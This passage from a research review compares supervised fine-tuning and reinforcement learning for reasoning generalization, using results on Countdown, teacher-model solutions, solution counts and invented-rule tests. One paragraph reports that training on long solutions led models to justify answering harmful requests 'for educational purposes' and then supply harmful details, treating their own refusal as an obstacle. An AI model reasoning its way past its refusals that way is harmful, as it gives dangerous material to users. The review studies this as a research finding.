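| The same, with the exploratory part removed | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Same problems, short solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
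| Countdown, long solutions | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The solutions in the third and fourth rows both leave out the long search for an answer. One set is clear and checked, while the other was written by humans and sometimes skips steps. Training on the human-written set lowered all four scores, even in mathematics. A team that used only that dataset could easily conclude that SFT itself does not generalize.

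Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, closely resembles the card game. Its solutions contain trial and error, backtracking and checking, but no science, so a gain of nearly nine points on GPQA can't come from new scientific knowledge. The improvement is real, but it probably comes from the model making better use of what it already knew.

This works only if the model has enough knowledge to use. InternLM2.5-20B, which started with lower scores, gained less than one point on MATH500 from Countdown. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the long mathematics solutions, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and its responses stayed long. Ren and colleagues conclude that weaker models copy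 the length of the solutions without learning the method. That fits the results, although all four models had the same training schedule, and the smallest might have done better with a different one.

### Whose solutions, and how many?

Checking that solutions are right does not make them equally useful. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected solutions to about 500,000 mathematics problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used the same problems for both and kept only right answers. Students trained on the gpt-oss solutions did better on average across five mathematics benchmarks:

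| Student model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | Trained on gpt-oss-120b's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Training loss showed the opposite pattern, falling to between 0.2 and 0.3 on DeepSeek's solutions but staying near 0.6 on those from gpt-oss. DeepSeek's solutions contained more tokens that were easy to predict, so the students could imitate them well without getting better at choosing the next step.

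Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's solutions often jumped to a new idea without following up the last one, and that the students did the same. Removing the solutions that branched most often raised the students' scores by an average of 3.6 points. This qualifies Ren and colleagues' suggestion that backtracking is part of what transfers. Some backtracking may help, but a model can also learn to jump between ideas without following them up. The tests covered only mathematics, so the study does not show whether the choice of teacher affects transfer to other subjects.

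Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, did test whether training on mathematics helps in other subjects. RL on mathematics problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on the same problems, with one correct solution for each, did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the general tasks.

Training on solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model transferred better than training on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. The best dataset of this size took 70% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B. This partly supports the idea that a model learns best from text similar to its own, though some variety also helped.

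The number of solutions mattered too. RL had used eight attempts per problem, so giving SFT only one solution per problem was not a fair comparison. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many right solutions as the RL run had produced, about 39,000, it came close to RL on the general tasks. When they added about 98,000 wrong solutions to match RL's total number of attempts, SFT did as well as RL. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

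Surprisingly, imitating wrong solutions helped. The researchers suggest this is because these solutions contain many sound steps before the mistake. They also had a language model label the methods in the solutions. They found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and that the trained models then used these methods more often on general tasks.

Hou and colleagues support this with a proof about a very simple network. Each question has several valid methods, and the SFT examples mostly show one of them. A network trained with SFT learns the common method and scores at most 50% on new questions that require a sufficiently rare one. RL rewards every right answer equally, so a network trained with it learns all the methods. The proof shows how coverage could matter, but it assumes that the network already links each clue in a question to its answer, so it does not establish that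 coverage explains the experiments.

Answer format, rather than reasoning, may explain a good part of these differences. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Guessing among up to ten options would score about 10%, so the SFT model had probably stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. MMLU-Pro and two other tasks, on which the base model scored 10.9% and 23.3%, account for about eight points of RL's average ten-point gain. More varied solutions may have made SFT models reason better or helped them keep to the format the tests required.

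### Putting RL to the same test

RL-trained models need the same scrutiny. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with RL on a benchmark's training questions and trained separate copies on its test questions. If the test measured something that the training questions did not teach, the copies trained on the test questions should score higher on it. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

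| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on a tenth of the training questions | RL on all the training questions | RL on the test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Training with RL on the test questions themselves brought almost no advantage. Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen questions from the same benchmark is no longer a sufficient sign of generalization. A more favourable reading is that the model memorised few individual questions, though the result doesn't show whether it learned a skill, a shortcut or a format. On HeadQA, a tenth of the training questions produced about nine tenths of the gain. Such a small set is unlikely to have taught the model that much medicine, so RL probably helped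 it use or express knowledge it already had.

The study found much larger gaps for SFT, but its SFT models are a poor comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after SFT on worked solutions to MATH's training questions. The HeadQA scores for SFT on the test questions are also identical to those for the untrained models at both sizes, possibly because of a copying error.

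Chen and colleagues then looked for weaknesses that ordinary test scores don't show. In one experiment, they trained five models, each on a different difficulty level of MATH. The models' average scores across all levels were nearly the same, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the model trained on that level beat the average of the others by 9.1 points, while the model trained on the easiest problems led by only 2.6 points on those. This suggests that practice on easy problems doesn't fully prepare a model for hard ones. However, the researchers measured each model's lead on the same problems it had trained on, so part of the lead could come from having seen them.

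In another experiment, they used RL to train two models on 2,000 problems with similar content, then tested them on increasingly different problems. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar problems and lost 2.5 on the least similar. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.25 points and lost 3.75 on the same groups. Each group had only 80 problems, so a change of 2.5 points amounts to two problems. The evidence that the benefit shrank is fairly convincing because both models showed it, but the evidence that RL did harm on the least similar problems is weak.

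The last experiment resembles the changed card rule. The researchers replaced a familiar math rule with an invented one and told the model to use it. For example, a problem might say that addition comes before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal to 20 instead of 14. The RL-trained models' accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% at 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% at 3 billion. In one example of the written reasoning, the model ignored the new rule and used the ordinary one.

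Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the models recite knowledge rather than reason flexibly. But the models still followed the invented rule in more than a third of the problems. The habit of using ordinary arithmetic surely comes mostly from pretraining. Because the researchers didn't run this test on a model without RL training, we can't tell whether RL strengthened the habit, weakened it or left it unchanged.

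### Gaining an ability and keeping one

A model may fail a test after fine-tuning because it never gained the ability or because it had the ability and lost it, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from treating these two outcomes as one. Chu and colleagues' model scored 80.8% with left and right before the extra SFT, so it already had the ability. Its later collapse is therefore evidence that it forgot the ability or learned a habit that blocked it, not that SFT failed to teach anything new.

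In the mathematics experiments, Huan and colleagues' SFT model gained 13.3 points in science but lost 26.9 points in following instructions. RL changes a model's probabilities less than SFT does, which is a good explanation for why the model keeps more of its old abilities. But this doesn't explain how the model improves at anything, because a model that training left unchanged would also keep every old ability.

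Ren and colleagues draw this distinction themselves. They started mainly from pretrained models without instruction training, to measure new gains with less interference from the loss of earlier training. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on the long mathematics solutions eventually improved its instruction following too. On InternLM2.5-20B, the solutions lowered instruction following from 51.1% to 46.9% but raised the GPQA score from 20.9% to 41.4%.

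The same training also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests. Before training, they often refused briefly. Afterwards, they tended to give a warning, justify answering "for educational purposes" and then provide the harmful details. Ren and colleagues found such self-justification in 67.3% of responses after training on long solutions, in 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the exploratory part, and in 6.3% from the base model. They suggest that the model had learned to look for ways round obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. If so, a general method had carried over to harmful requests, where it was unwanted.

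### What still separates the studies

The studies that compare SFT with RL or respond to that comparison gave SFT very different conditions:

| Study | What SFT learned from | Test | Result for SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Answers under one fixed rule | New rules and images | Worse than before training |
| Huan and colleagues | Worked solutions, 1.5 passes | Other subjects | Gains in science and planning, losses elsewhere |
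| Lin and colleagues | Worked solutions, varied instructions | New rules and harder puzzles | Mostly level with or above RL |
| Ren and colleagues | Worked solutions, eight passes | Other subjects | Broad gains for strong models, weaker refusals |
| Hou and colleagues | As many solutions as RL used | Other subjects | Level with or above RL |

The researchers agree that SFT on bare answers with one fixed instruction is a poor way to teach a rule that may change, but they disagree about why worked solutions sometimes fail too. Huan and colleagues later attributed this to the solutions having come from another model. But Ren and colleagues also used another model's solutions and got broad gains, after about 640 parameter updates instead of roughly 140. More training may sometimes overcome the disadvantage of unfamiliar text, but when Li and colleagues tripled the length of training for two of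 their student models, the gap between the two teachers remained.

Even the comparison between Huan's and Ren's results is uncertain, because the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, scored 60.4% on MATH500 before fine-tuning in one study and 77.8% in the other. The prompts or scoring must have differed, so part of the apparent effect of training could come from how the models were tested.

Researchers also haven't settled how much SFT depends on RL having been used elsewhere. Lin's best results and most of Hou's relied on solutions from RL-trained models, so SFT was passing on successful methods that RL had already found. This makes SFT a good way to spread an ability, but we learn less from these experiments about how to discover one.

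Neither method clearly wins when both have equal resources, partly because "equal" can mean several things. RL did better when Chu and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation, but SFT matched RL when Hou and colleagues gave both the same number of solutions. Ren and colleagues used the same base model, problems and number of updates for both methods, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, with mixed results on other tasks. They caution that the total computation differed and that RL is sensitive to how researchers design the reward. A more decisive experiment would train separate versions of one base model on its own correct solutions and on a larger model's, using both one pass and eight passes through the data, and compare each version with RL on new and old abilities.
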